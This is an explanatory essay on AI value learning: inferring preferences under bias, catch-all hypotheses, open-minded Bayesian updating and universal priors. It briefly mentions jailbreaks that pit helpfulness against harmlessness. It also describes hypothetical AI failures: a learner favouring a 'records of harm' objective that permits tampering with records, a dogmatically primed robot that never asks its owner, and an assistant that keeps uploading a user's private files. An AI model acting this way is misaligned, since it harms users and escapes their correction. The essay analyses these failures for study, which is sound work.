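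Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards) work by making helpfulness conflict with harmlessness. Penalising answers with widely spread scores made the reward model much less likely to prefer jailbroken responses. But a wide spread of scores doesn't show who disagrees or whose preferences should count. If a designer penalised every answer that divides users, the chatbot might still avoid mentioning the grant.

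### An assistance game with real people

*AssistanceZero* (2025) tests whether a learner trained on an imperfect model of people can still help real ones. Its assistant helps players build houses in a version of Minecraft. The player knows what the house should look like, but the assistant has to infer it from what she builds. The researchers trained the assistant with simulated players, and their best simulations combined imitation of human play with a search through possible moves.

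In one set of simulations, the assistant reduced the number of blocks the player placed or broke from about 200 to 158 and raised the share of the house completed from 71% to 80%. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant. They rated it considerably more helpful than an assistant trained by a method similar to the early stages of language-model training, and nearly as helpful as an expert human.

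This is good evidence that an inexact model of people can still be useful. The formal model assumes that a player's next action depends only on the current state of the game and her goal, while a real player may also remember what the assistant did earlier and change how she signals what she wants. But mistakes are easy to correct in this setting. When the assistant built the walls of one house too high, the player broke one of the extra blocks and the assistant removed the rest.

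## Learning the model of feedback together with the values

A robot that knows a person's biases can learn more from her behaviour, but designers rarely know them. They could let the robot infer her biases and her values together, much as the robot arm inferred β along with the objective. However, the more freedom the robot has in modelling how she makes choices, the more objectives fit her behaviour.

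### A planner and a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Any reward function can fit any policy, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always return that policy.

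Suppose the robot's owner always chooses quiet cleaning over fast cleaning. Three planner–reward pairs explain this:

| Her planner | Value of quiet | Value of fast | Her choice | Best for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | 1 | 0 | Quiet | Quiet |
| Picks the worst option | −1 | 0 | Quiet | Fast |
| Picks quiet whatever the values | 0 | 0 | Quiet | Either |

If the robot gives each pair a probability of 1/3, quiet cleaning has an expected value of (1 − 1 + 0)/3 = 0, the same as fast cleaning. Seeing a thousand more quiet choices wouldn't change this, because the odds between pairs that predict the same behaviour stay at their prior values. New options could have separated a dislike of noise from worry about the floor, but they don't help here, because someone who always does the best thing under R behaves the same in every environment as someone who always does the worst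 thing under −R.

Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is another action, and under the planner in the second row she would say whatever leads to the result she likes least. If she reached for the off switch, a robot that assumed this planner would take it as evidence that its plan was good.

The Boltzmann model has the same ambiguity. In a single choice, the probabilities depend on β × value, so reversing the sign of both leaves the probabilities unchanged. The robot arm's designers avoided the problem by considering only positive values of β. The demonstrations could not have justified that restriction, though few people would object to it.

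When the planner is unknown, the observation model becomes an average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

where π is the person's policy. The designer no longer has to choose one planner, but she has to choose P(p), the prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how bad things can get without any assumptions about p. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function, compatible with everything it has seen, under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible behaviour would.

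### Why simplicity does not select the intended pair

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object. A prior based on it typically halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of complexity.

The first step of their argument takes the shortest program for any planner and reward that together fit the person's behaviour. Running that planner on that reward gives her policy. A few more lines of code turn the policy into a planner that always returns it, paired with a reward of zero everywhere. A few different lines give a reward of 1 for whatever she would do in each situation and 0 for anything else, paired with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Negating both parts of this second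 pair gives a third, whose planner takes the lowest immediate reward. All three pairs are therefore almost as short as the shortest pair, and none helps identify what she wants.

The second step is that the intended pair, which people would consider reasonable, is longer. A program that specifies it has to include which parts of her behaviour are mistakes and how large they are. In experiments on anchoring, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Her policy includes what she would pay in each case, but not what she would have paid without the bias. Armstrong and Mindermann support this step with qualitative arguments and call it a conjecture.

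The formal results also assume that the programming language is "reasonable", meaning it can express operations such as negation and taking a maximum in a few lines. Simplicity would select the intended pair in a language that wrote it as the single character 0, but designing that language requires knowing the intended pair. Penalising long running times as well as long programs doesn't solve the problem, at least if planners can read the code of a reward function.

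The second step is open to doubt even if the first is right. The intended pair is complicated, but so is any program that reproduces a person's behaviour. If people do work by pursuing goals imperfectly, the intended pair might be the shortest such program, and the three degenerate pairs, which are built from it, would be slightly longer. A similar two-step argument would also seem to show that simplicity can't identify the laws of physics, since one could always replace them with a "law" that lists everything that happens.

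This objection has some merit, but it does not deal with the negated pair. If the intended pair is 10 bits shorter than its negation, a simplicity prior favours it by about 1,000 to 1, which would be enough for most decisions. But the theorem shows only that the two lengths are close, not which is shorter. In a language where "take the largest" and "take the smallest" are equally short commands, the negated pair could be as short as the intended one, or shorter. A physicist who only wants predictions can use either of two theories that predict the same events, whereas a value learner that picks the negated pair will work against the person.

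### Joint inference with a short list of biases

Joint inference can work well when the list of possible planners is limited. *Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) simulates Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last. One learner models her as rational apart from random noise, and infers both the noise level and how much she values finishing. After she has waited six days, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she does the task on day nine, the learner attributes all her behavior to noise and returns roughly to its prior.

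A second learner also considers hyperbolic discounting, a bias that gives extra weight to immediate costs and rewards and so leads people to put things off. It never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care, because her actual bias is among those it considers. Someone else might start a paper late because she underestimates how long it will take, and then miss several nights' sleep. A learner that knows only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives this example and adds that nobody would want an assistant to delete the draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

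### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to do without a list by replacing the planner with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Because the network is differentiable, a computer can adjust either the network or the reward until the policy matches the person's behaviour.

To avoid the impossibility result, they had to add assumptions. The first is that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough on its own, since someone who always minimises −R also plans consistently. They tried two further assumptions separately. In one method, the learner is given the person's rewards for some tasks, learns her planner from those, and uses it to infer her rewards in the rest. The other method uses no known rewards but assumes that she is close to optimal. It first trains a network to imitate a simulated optimal agent,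 then adjusts this planner and the inferred rewards together.

The experiments used random 14 × 14 gridworlds with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. The 12 simulated demonstrators included an optimal planner, two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and planners that were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type had versions with and without Boltzmann noise. The learner received 8,000 policies and, in the first method, the rewards for 7,000 of them. The score is the reward earned by planning optimally for the inferred objective, as a percentage of the maximum.

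| Method | All 12 demonstrators | Optimal | Optimal with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann noise | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network, learns planner from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Network, learns both, starting near optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Network, learns both, no starting point | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimality | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

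Both successful learning methods beat the fixed assumptions on average. Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the neural planner's inaccuracy hurt performance more than learning the biases helped, because an exact planner reached 98.1% with the optimal demonstrator. The exact planner also beat the learned planners with every other noise-free demonstrator. But with noisy ones it sometimes failed almost completely, and its average was well below theirs. The results favor learning more than the paper's summary suggests, although an exact planner that allowed for the right amount of noise would presumably have done better too.

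When the researchers moved the walls, the method in the fifth row predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. Yet the rewards the fifth-row method inferred were almost worthless. Starting near optimality led to better inferred rewards by ruling out explanations that fit the demonstrator's behaviour but get the demonstrator's values wrong.

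The demonstrators were all simulated, and each had the same biases in every gridworld. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks. A real person also could not supply 8,000 complete policies. Skalse and Abate expect learned behavioural models to contain errors too, so their results on small errors still apply.

### Why better prediction is not enough

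In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers even this idealized problem wide open.

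Better prediction can't solve the problem, because the learner already predicts perfectly. The most accurate model of a chess player reproduces her blunders along with her good moves. To play better on her behalf, a machine has to know which moves were blunders, and it can't learn that from predictive accuracy alone. Christiano therefore calls the model of her errors "the main affair". He accepts that simple error models have worked in narrow domains, where people behave approximately rationally. Such models may be good enough for driving from one place to another, but he doubts they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

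When prediction is imperfect, selecting for accuracy can favour the wrong values. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 days correctly, while one that includes her real goal but gets two days wrong for some other reason predicts only 98. They grant that it is reasonable to reply that details of how she works would reveal the goal. But they point out that language models based on simple word sequences had long predicted text better than models based on grammar, so a model closer to the real mechanism doesn't always predict better.

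### Assumptions and evidence that could separate the pairs

Stuart Armstrong responds by making the missing assumptions explicit. His post *Normative assumptions* defines them as assumptions that distinguish between planner–reward pairs that generate the same policy. Examples include requiring β to be positive, starting a neural planner near optimality, and assuming that people's stated regrets are accurate. If the owner says she regrets a day of fast cleaning, the last assumption counts against the second row of the table, under which fast cleaning was the best thing for her.

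People also express regret out of politeness, or about a sensible bet that happened to lose. In a companion post on regret, also called *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong says that the assumption helps somewhat when combined with a preference for simplicity, but that getting the most from it requires a much better understanding of when regret is genuine. One could ask people whether a particular regret was sincere, but would then have to trust those answers instead. He also warns against building a machine that merely minimises regret. Such a machine might, for example, keep people from finding out what they had missed.

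An observer can also learn about a person's values from how she reaches her decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. Her call is consistent with wanting his money and thinking her hand is better, but also with wanting to flatter him by losing and thinking his is better. If an observer could see that she was calculating the odds from her cards and calling when she expected to win, this would favour the first explanation. But he would have to know that he had correctly identified the part of her brain that represents "I expect to win", and a mistake could reverse his conclusion. Choices, answers and brain measurements each need an observation model, so combining them helps most when the errors in those models are unrelated.

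A robot can learn a person's bias from tasks where her rewards are known, and knowing the bias can make her other behaviour informative. Suppose, in a setup similar to one from Chan and colleagues, that two prizes lie on either side of a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever prize she prefers, while an optimist risks it and heads for her favourite. A robot that had learned of her optimism in the known tasks could infer her preference from the direction she took. *Supervised Reward Inference*, the 2025 proposal to learn a mapping from behaviour to rewards, relies on the same kind of data. These inferences can be wrong if the experimenters are mistaken about what people wanted in the known tasks, or if a bias differs between tasks, for example if people are optimistic about holes but not about money.

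A designer can also build in a more realistic model of planning. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model people who plan a little, act, and then plan again. Their system can infer a goal even from actions that fail to reach it, which would help a robot assist someone about to make a mistake. But a person can also fail because she believes something false. Steinhardt and Evans mention someone who walks to a café without knowing it has closed. A learner that assumes she knew might infer that she wanted a walk.

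Language models might supply many of these assumptions at once. Armstrong argues in *Preferences as an instinctive stance* that people understand one another through an evolved "empathy machine", which an AI would lack unless someone built it in. Novels, advice columns and court reports are full of judgements about what people wanted and where they went wrong, so a model trained on human writing may have acquired some of this ability. It would probably assign a low probability to the hypothesis that the owner secretly hates quiet. But writing also contains self-serving excuses and the assumptions of particular cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A language model could confidently apply a common explanation to someone who acted for different reasons.

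### If there is no true reward function to find

Planner–reward inference assumes that there is a reward function to recover. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges this assumption, along with the idea that people approximately maximise expected utility. It argues that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them, and that people construct their preferences rather than having a complete set in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence of some instability of this kind, from studies in which the order of survey questions changed what people said about their values, and in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. If a learner questions someone in one order and becomes certain of a single reward function, that function partly reflects the order of the questions.

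Armstrong goes further, treating "this person has preferences R" as an interpretation that people adopt for a purpose rather than a fact about the world. On his view, a superintelligent machine could predict human behaviour perfectly, conclude that people are fully rational, and not be wrong. Christiano likewise suspects that progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question is badly defined than to answer it.

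These views undermine the search for one correct answer, but they don't make all answers equally good. Reasonable people could disagree about whether Alice's eight days of rest were a lapse or part of what she wanted, but hardly anyone would say she was trying to fail. An assistant could justify reminding her of the deadline on either reasonable interpretation, but could justify blocking her games until she finished only if the rest was a lapse. The designer needs assumptions just strong enough to rule out the perverse explanations to justify the reminder. More observations of Alice may never settle whether to block the games, and she has a better claim than the designer to decide that.

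## Reserving probability for objectives nobody has thought of

The document assistant that could represent only speed became 97% sure that its user wanted slowness, but the user wanted privacy. The assistant's designer couldn't list an objective she had never thought of, but she could have suspected that her list was incomplete. She could have included that suspicion in the prior as a catch-all hypothesis, which is the hypothesis that none of the stated ones is true. If the catch-all starts at 10%, the stated hypotheses share the other 90%, and the learner can reassign some of the catch-all's probability when somebody proposes an unlisted objective.

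### Theories that nobody had conceived

The statistician George Barnard raised the underlying problem with Leonard Savage in a 1962 discussion, part of which *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) reprints. Probabilities add up to one only over a complete list of possibilities, and Barnard thought nobody could ever list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data. Savage held that one can always complete the list by adding "something else", though he granted that its predictions would be vague.

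Abner Shimony, a philosopher and physicist, made the idea part of a theory of scientific reasoning in his 1970 essay *Scientific Inference*. On his account, scientists compare a short list of "seriously proposed" hypotheses and leave everything else to a catch-all, to which he declined to assign a numerical probability. His main rule, as he restates it in *Vindication*, is that every seriously proposed hypothesis should start with enough probability to have a chance of acceptance. He admitted that any exact definition of "seriously proposed" would be arbitrary and that a loose one leaves a lot to personal judgement. He preferred a broad reading, which admits proposals made in the kind of circumstances that have produced good guesses before and would presumably admit a user's complaint.

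The philosopher Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) gives historical grounds for expecting such gaps. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence supported well and that later scientists accepted. Several of his cases come from nineteenth-century work on heredity. Darwin supposed that the parts of the body give off particles, which collect in the reproductive cells and shape the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and offspring might resemble each other because both grow from the same inherited material, an explanation Francis Galton proposed a few years later.

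Stanford's argument concerns fundamental theories about things that nobody could observe, and a list of what people want from a cleaning robot may be easier to complete. Still, a designer could use the same kind of record to set the catch-all's prior probability. A company could count how often its users' complaints concerned something missing from its earlier lists, although this count wouldn't show how to update the probability.

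### The missing likelihood

Bayes' rule needs to know how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, and "something else" doesn't determine that. Suppose a learner has one stated hypothesis, with a prior probability of 90%, and a catch-all with 10%. It then makes an observation that had a probability of 0.2 under the stated hypothesis. If x is the probability of the same observation under the catch-all,

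P(catch-all | D) = 0.1 × x / (0.1 × x + 0.9 × 0.2)

Setting x at 0.02 gives the catch-all a posterior of about 1%, setting it at 0.2 leaves the catch-all at 10%, and setting it at 1 gives about 36%. The catch-all includes hypotheses that made the observation certain and others that made it impossible, so x is the average probability of the observation under all of them. Calculating that average would require a prior over these unstated hypotheses.

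More evidence widens the range of probabilities the catch-all could end up with, depending on how well the unknown objective is assumed to predict the user's choices. Suppose the document assistant starts with a 10% catch-all and divides the rest equally among its three hypotheses about speed. It could treat the catch-all as neutral and have it assign a probability of 1/2 to each of the user's 20 choices, much as the robot arm in effect did when it attributed poorly explained behaviour to a low β. The catch-all then falls to 0.9%, even though the user's true objective is inside it, because "wants slowness" predicts her choices better than chance. If the unknown objective is instead assumed to make all 20 choices certain, the catch-all rises above 99.9%.

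The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), avoids the difficulty by comparing theories two at a time. The ratio of their posteriors depends only on their own priors and likelihoods, so the catch-all drops out. This ratio is enough to choose between two theories, but a value learner also has to decide whether to act on its most probable hypothesis at all, and the ratio doesn't help with that.

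### Adding hypotheses as people think of them

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, set out what they call open-minded Bayesianism. Their catch-all is the set of all probability distributions over the evidence that are not covered by the stated hypotheses. They give it a prior τ and a likelihood, without assigning values to either. When somebody proposes a new hypothesis, the learner gives it part of τ, a step the philosopher John Earman had called "shaving off" from the catch-all. The learner then recalculates everything from the old evidence, as if the new hypothesis had been listed from the beginning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* illustrates shaving off with the discovery of a disease, which turns part of "some other cause" into an explicit explanation of a patient's symptoms.

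In Wenmackers and Romeijn's example, a food inspector tests dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected if the kitchen takes proper precautions and 20% if it doesn't. All five of her tests come back positive. That result favours the careless kitchen by more than three million to one, but even a careless kitchen would produce it only about three times in 10,000. So she thinks of a third explanation, that her test strips are contaminated and always show positive. With equal priors, the same five results favour contaminated strips over a careless kitchen by 3,125 to 1.

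The document assistant could recover the same way if the user complained about where her files were going and the designer moved 5 of the catch-all's 10 percentage points to "wants privacy". The 20 choices already recorded are about 55 times as likely under the privacy hypothesis as under the slowness hypothesis, so the probability of privacy would immediately rise to about 90% among the stated hypotheses.

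Between such additions, Wenmackers and Romeijn have the learner leave the catch-all out of its calculations and treat every probability as conditional on the current list. Before the complaint, the assistant would have been 97% sure of slowness, assuming its list was complete. They accept that their method yields only conditional beliefs. This is acceptable for a person, who can decide for herself how seriously to take the assumption, but a machine that has to act needs a rule for deciding that.

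### Newcomers that fit the past too well

A standard Bayesian learner will eventually forecast correctly if its hypotheses include the true one. In *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) show that an open-minded learner, which can add new hypotheses as they are proposed, keeps this guarantee once the true hypothesis has been proposed if the proposals eventually stop, but not if they continue forever.

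If nothing limits how much probability a learner gives to new hypotheses, its forecasts can fail to converge even when the true hypothesis is on its list. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the learner's list includes that hypothesis. Every so often, somebody proposes a new hypothesis that predicts tails on the next toss with certainty, and the learner gives it a probability of 20%. Each time, the learner's forecast for tails jumps to at least 20%, so it never settles at the correct 10%.

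Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that limiting the reserve isn't enough to protect a learner from new hypotheses fitted to past data. Suppose a learner is watching a fair coin, with "fair" on its list and 10% of its probability in a catch-all. Each new hypothesis gets half of what remains in the catch-all, so the tenth starts with a prior of about 1 in 10,000. Each one is constructed to give the exact sequence of past tosses a probability of 1, and then to forecast, say, a 90% chance of heads on the next toss. If every other hypothesis gave each of the last 20 tosses a probability of 1/2, those tosses favour the tenth by about a million to one. It ends up at least 100 times as probable as all the others together, and the learner adopts its forecast. Each additional toss doubles the advantage of a hypothesis fitted this way, so the next one can do the same with half the prior if it is added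 after enough tosses.

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't rule this out, even though "fair" never loses its place in the prior, because the theorem applies to forecasts that all come from one prior. This learner rewrites its prior each time it adds a hypothesis, and credits the new hypothesis with successes on earlier tosses that it wasn't used to forecast. The forecasts that the learner actually made don't contain a grain of truth, although each of the rewritten priors does.

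Wenmackers and Romeijn had worried about the opposite problem, which Earman raised, that later theories might get such small shares of the catch-all that they stand no chance. They reply that a reserve without a definite value can't run low. Sterkenburg and de Heide answer that such a reserve doesn't limit the shares of later theories either, and their example shows that even tiny shares can be too large.

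Their repair uses a device from research on online prediction. When a newcomer arrives, the learner acts as though the newcomer had forecast the past exactly as well as the learner itself did. The old evidence then neither helps nor hurts it, so it starts with its share of the prior and has to earn any more from new observations. If the reserve falls from τ to τ′ when a newcomer joins, the probability of each older hypothesis shrinks by a factor of (1 − τ)/(1 − τ′). Multiplied over all the newcomers, these factors telescope:

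total factor = (1 − first reserve) / (1 − last reserve) ≥ 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

False hypotheses can dilute the true one by at most 10% in total, however many are added, which is a loss of about 0.11 nats. The learner therefore still gives the truth positive weight (a "grain of truth"), and its forecasts converge. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove this convergence for forecasts of the next observation and conjecture that it extends to forecasts of the whole future.

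The new rule makes the assistant slower to learn what the user wants. "Wants privacy" enters its list of hypotheses with a probability of about 5%, because the 20 earlier choices no longer count in its favour. It becomes more probable than the slowness hypothesis only after the user has picked three more services that are both private and fast. She picked such a service in one out of five earlier choices, so this could take about 15 more, and the assistant would keep uploading her files until then.

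Whether old evidence should count seems to depend on where the hypothesis came from. If the user says that she cares about privacy, she hasn't tailored the hypothesis to the assistant's records, so her past choices are a fair test of it. But if a language model reads the records and writes an explanation to fit them, the good fit is very weak evidence for that explanation. Sterkenburg and de Heide concede that scientists rarely keep accepting new hypotheses when the ones they have are working. Software that proposes a new objective after every surprising choice could come much closer to their worst case.

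### Whether the old odds should stay fixed

Economists studying "growing awareness" reached a similar updating rule. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013), in *"Reverse Bayesianism"*, start from a person's choices between bets. They assume, roughly, that discovering a new possibility doesn't change how she ranks bets that depend only on the old ones. The new possibility therefore lowers the probabilities of the old ones by the same proportion, so the odds between any two of them stay the same, as they do under Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule.

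Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021) argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that this can't be a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who said she would be working late, go into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't crossed your mind. An affair now seems less likely relative to friendship than it did before, although you had already considered both possibilities.

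The document assistant faces the same situation. Before the user complained, the odds were about 37 to 1 that she preferred slow services rather than being indifferent to speed. Someone who chooses purely for privacy is indifferent to speed, so once privacy has reached 90% on the old evidence, the odds are about 9 to 1 that she is indifferent. An assistant that kept the old odds would still believe, wrongly, that she probably likes slow services.

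The two rules are compatible if a hypothesis is a complete set of predictions, as it is for Wenmackers and Romeijn. "She doesn't care about speed and chooses at random" is a hypothesis in this sense, and its odds against slowness stay at 1 to 37. "She doesn't care about speed" is a looser claim that is also true under the new hypothesis, so its probability should rise. A value learner usually needs to assess the looser kind of claim, and preserving the odds there can perpetuate an old mistake.

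### An objective without utilities

A scientist can leave "something else" as a bare possibility. A value learner has to multiply probabilities by values, and an objective that nobody has stated doesn't assign a value to anything. If the assistant gives 10% to the catch-all, the expected advantage of uploading the file to the slow website is

0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × (unknown)

If the unknown term is the same for every act, it cancels out, and the assistant acts as if it had no catch-all. If the unknown objective can matter no more than speed does, the term lies between −1 and 1, and the assistant still uploads the file. The catch-all changes the decision only if the upload could be almost nine times as bad for the user as slowness is good. If there is no limit on how bad the upload could be, the catch-all can lead the assistant to any act, depending on the number somebody chooses for the term.

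Karni and Vierø address part of this in a later paper on awareness of unawareness (2017). Their decision maker assigns a utility to consequences she can't yet describe, which expresses her attitude to the unknown, whether dread or excitement. A person's choices reveal this utility. The document assistant has no attitude of its own to reveal, so its designer has to pick one.

The designer could instead supply a rule, such as "pause and ask when the catch-all is too probable". This rule doesn't follow from the catch-all, because some unstated objectives make pausing harmful. For a car in the fast lane or a robot halfway through an operation, stopping may be the worst option. A designer who chooses the rule is judging that pausing is acceptable under most of the objectives a person might have. That judgment is reasonable for a program that converts documents, but it needs to be reconsidered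 in every new setting.

### The case for keeping a reserve

The best argument for a catch-all is that a rough one is often good enough for deciding when to ask. Suppose a question costs the user 0.05, and let L be how much worse than expected an act could turn out under an objective that nobody listed. The assistant should ask first if

P(catch-all) × L > 0.05

Uploading a private file can't be undone, so the designer might set L at 20. The assistant then asks whenever the catch-all has a probability above 0.25%. After the 20 choices, the catch-all's probability was 0.9% under the neutral assumption and over 99.9% under the most generous one, so the assistant asks either way. For a conversion on the user's own computer, which she can delete, L might be 0.05, and the assistant never needs to ask. The catch-all's vague likelihood affects the decision only when L is between these two values.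 L is also a guess, but designers already make similar guesses when they decide which commands need a confirmation.

Under the neutral assumption, the catch-all's probability keeps shrinking as long as a false hypothesis fits better than chance. After 40 choices like these, it would fall to about 0.025%, and the assistant would stop asking about uploads. The designer can prevent this by never letting the probability fall below, say, 1%. That departs from Bayes' rule, but the probability fell only because of a likelihood she had made up.

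An unnecessary reserve also does little harm. Under Sterkenburg and de Heide's rule, a 10% catch-all sets back a correct hypothesis by at most 0.11 nats over the learner's lifetime, about a tenth of what a single choice between a slow and a fast service can contribute. The reserve lets a new objective join the list with a positive probability, which a closed list never allows.

Shimony warned against taking such doubts too far. He wrote that if the mere possibility of some unspecified bias undermined every test of a hypothesis, scepticism would block inquiry altogether. Similarly, a machine that asked about everything would be useless, and its owner would soon approve requests without reading them. The machine will ask fewer questions if it decides whether to ask based on what is at stake.

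The question should also tell the user what the assistant is about to do, including that the website will keep a copy, since the user may not know this. The assistant should mention the copy even though none of its hypotheses treats it as important.

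## Broad and universal priors over objectives

A catch-all reserves some probability for objectives that nobody has stated. A more ambitious designer would try to include them all from the start. No evidence can raise a prior probability of zero, so the statistician Dennis Lindley advised never giving zero probability to anything that is logically possible. If the document assistant's prior had made privacy a million times less likely than slowness, privacy would have started about 14 nats behind. Her choices favoured privacy by an average of 0.2 nats each, so about 70 of them would have closed the gap.

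### Every computable hypothesis

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, took this advice about as far as it can go. His class contains every process that a computer program can describe, including random ones, and his prior halves with each extra bit of program. The learner's probability for a record of observations x is

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x)

where ν(x) is the probability of that record under the process ν, K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, and the sum runs over every process in the class. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for the true process, μ. Taking logarithms gives the dominance bound:

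−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) + K(μ) × ln 2

The left side is the learner's total log loss, and −ln μ(x) is the loss of someone who knew the true process from the start. If that process takes 100 bits to describe, the grain-of-truth argument applies with a grain of 2^(−100), so the learner's total excess loss is at most 100 × 0.693 ≈ 69 nats, however long it observes. Over a million observations, that averages less than 0.0001 nats each. The bound doesn't require the observations to be independent or the world to stay the same.

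Learning still takes longer when the true objective has a long description. Suppose a false objective takes only 20 bits to describe, 80 fewer than the true one. The prior odds are then about 10^24 to 1 against the true objective, and the learner needs 80 × 0.693 ≈ 55 nats of evidence before the true objective becomes the more probable of the two. If each observation favours the true objective by 0.05 nats on average, that takes about 1,100 observations. At the document assistant's 0.2 nats per choice, it would take about 280 choices, and the assistant would keep uploading files during that time.

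A hundred bits is also only about a dozen characters of text. A program that reproduces one person's choices might need a million bits. Guessing at even odds loses ln 2 per two-way choice, so in that case the bound can't guarantee that the learner does better than guessing until it has seen more than a million choices. A learner that already knew a lot about people in general would do better, because it would need only the extra bits that distinguish this user.

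### Predictions that leave the objective open

The dominance bound limits prediction errors, but it doesn't help the learner choose between objectives that predict the same observations, such as a dislike of noise and a worry about the floor. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that matters more for safety. Under one theory, a warning signal means that harm has occurred, while under another it means that someone has recorded harm. The theories make identical predictions as long as the recording system works. If it fails, the data still come from that system, so they give no reason to expect the learner to favour the theory about real harm.

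With a universal prior, the odds between the two theories stay fixed by their program lengths. If the theory about records were five bits shorter, it would always be 32 times as probable. It could well be shorter, since a program that predicts the data has to compute the records anyway, while "harm" needs a further definition. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners and rewards gives another reason not to expect simplicity to pick out the intended objective. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting any tampering with the records as a harm in its own right. The two theories agree until the first tampering, so a system that always avoids it never reaches a case where they disagree.

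### A bad choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or formally, on the universal Turing machine that runs it. This hardly matters for prediction, because a translator from one language to another has a fixed length. Changing the language therefore changes every K by at most a constant and adds at most a constant to the learner's total loss. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that no similar bound holds for a learner that acts.

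They study AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI puts a universal prior on every computable environment and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter pick any computable policy π and construct an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, the environment gives it a reward of zero for ever. They then define a new prior,

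ξ′ = ½ × (punishing environment) + (ε/2) × ξ

which is still universal, because it still gives every computable environment a positive weight. While the agent follows π, the punishing environment and ξ make the same predictions, so the punishing environment keeps a posterior weight of 1/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, that is 99%. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so departing from π is worth at most 0.0099, and the agent will stick to π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

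Suppose the policy is "clean fast and never ask". Asking the owner a question is an action like any other, so a robot with this prior expects it to ruin everything and never asks. The prior thus removes the curiosity about the owner that a broad prior was supposed to create. The robot still predicts well. Its forecasts are identical to those of ξ on the path it follows, and its total loss on any path exceeds that of ξ by at most ln 200 ≈ 5.3 nats.

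Their second construction is the indifference prior, for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. In the new language, every program begins with m bits that scramble the agent's actions. The actions have no effect on what the agent expects to see when it averages over all possible scramblings, so every policy looks equally good.

Nobody would choose either language by accident, and Leike and Hutter call both unnatural, but "natural" is hard to define. One attempt to define it, using a stable weighting of machines by how easily they simulate one another, failed because no such weighting exists. A designer could require short translators to and from some standard language, but would then have to choose the standard language. This requirement would also exclude little. For ε = 0.01, the dogmatic language needs only seven bits to run programs from the original one. The translator in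 the other direction has to describe the original machine, ε and the policy, but a simple policy such as doing nothing takes few bits to describe.

The problem comes from too little exploration, and it affects Bayesian agents in general if their designers can reweight the prior freely. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves a version of this result for classes that don't contain the learner's own mixture, by giving each environment a punishing twin with a much higher weight. In a standard class of environments, an agent avoids the problem if it can recover from any mistake and cares enough about the distant future. In other cases, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes, it helps to add exploration such as Thompson sampling. But Leike and Hutter point out that one such agent has to try actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous,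 and an owner would not want her robot to learn by experiment which of her possessions she can do without.

### What a computable learner leaves out

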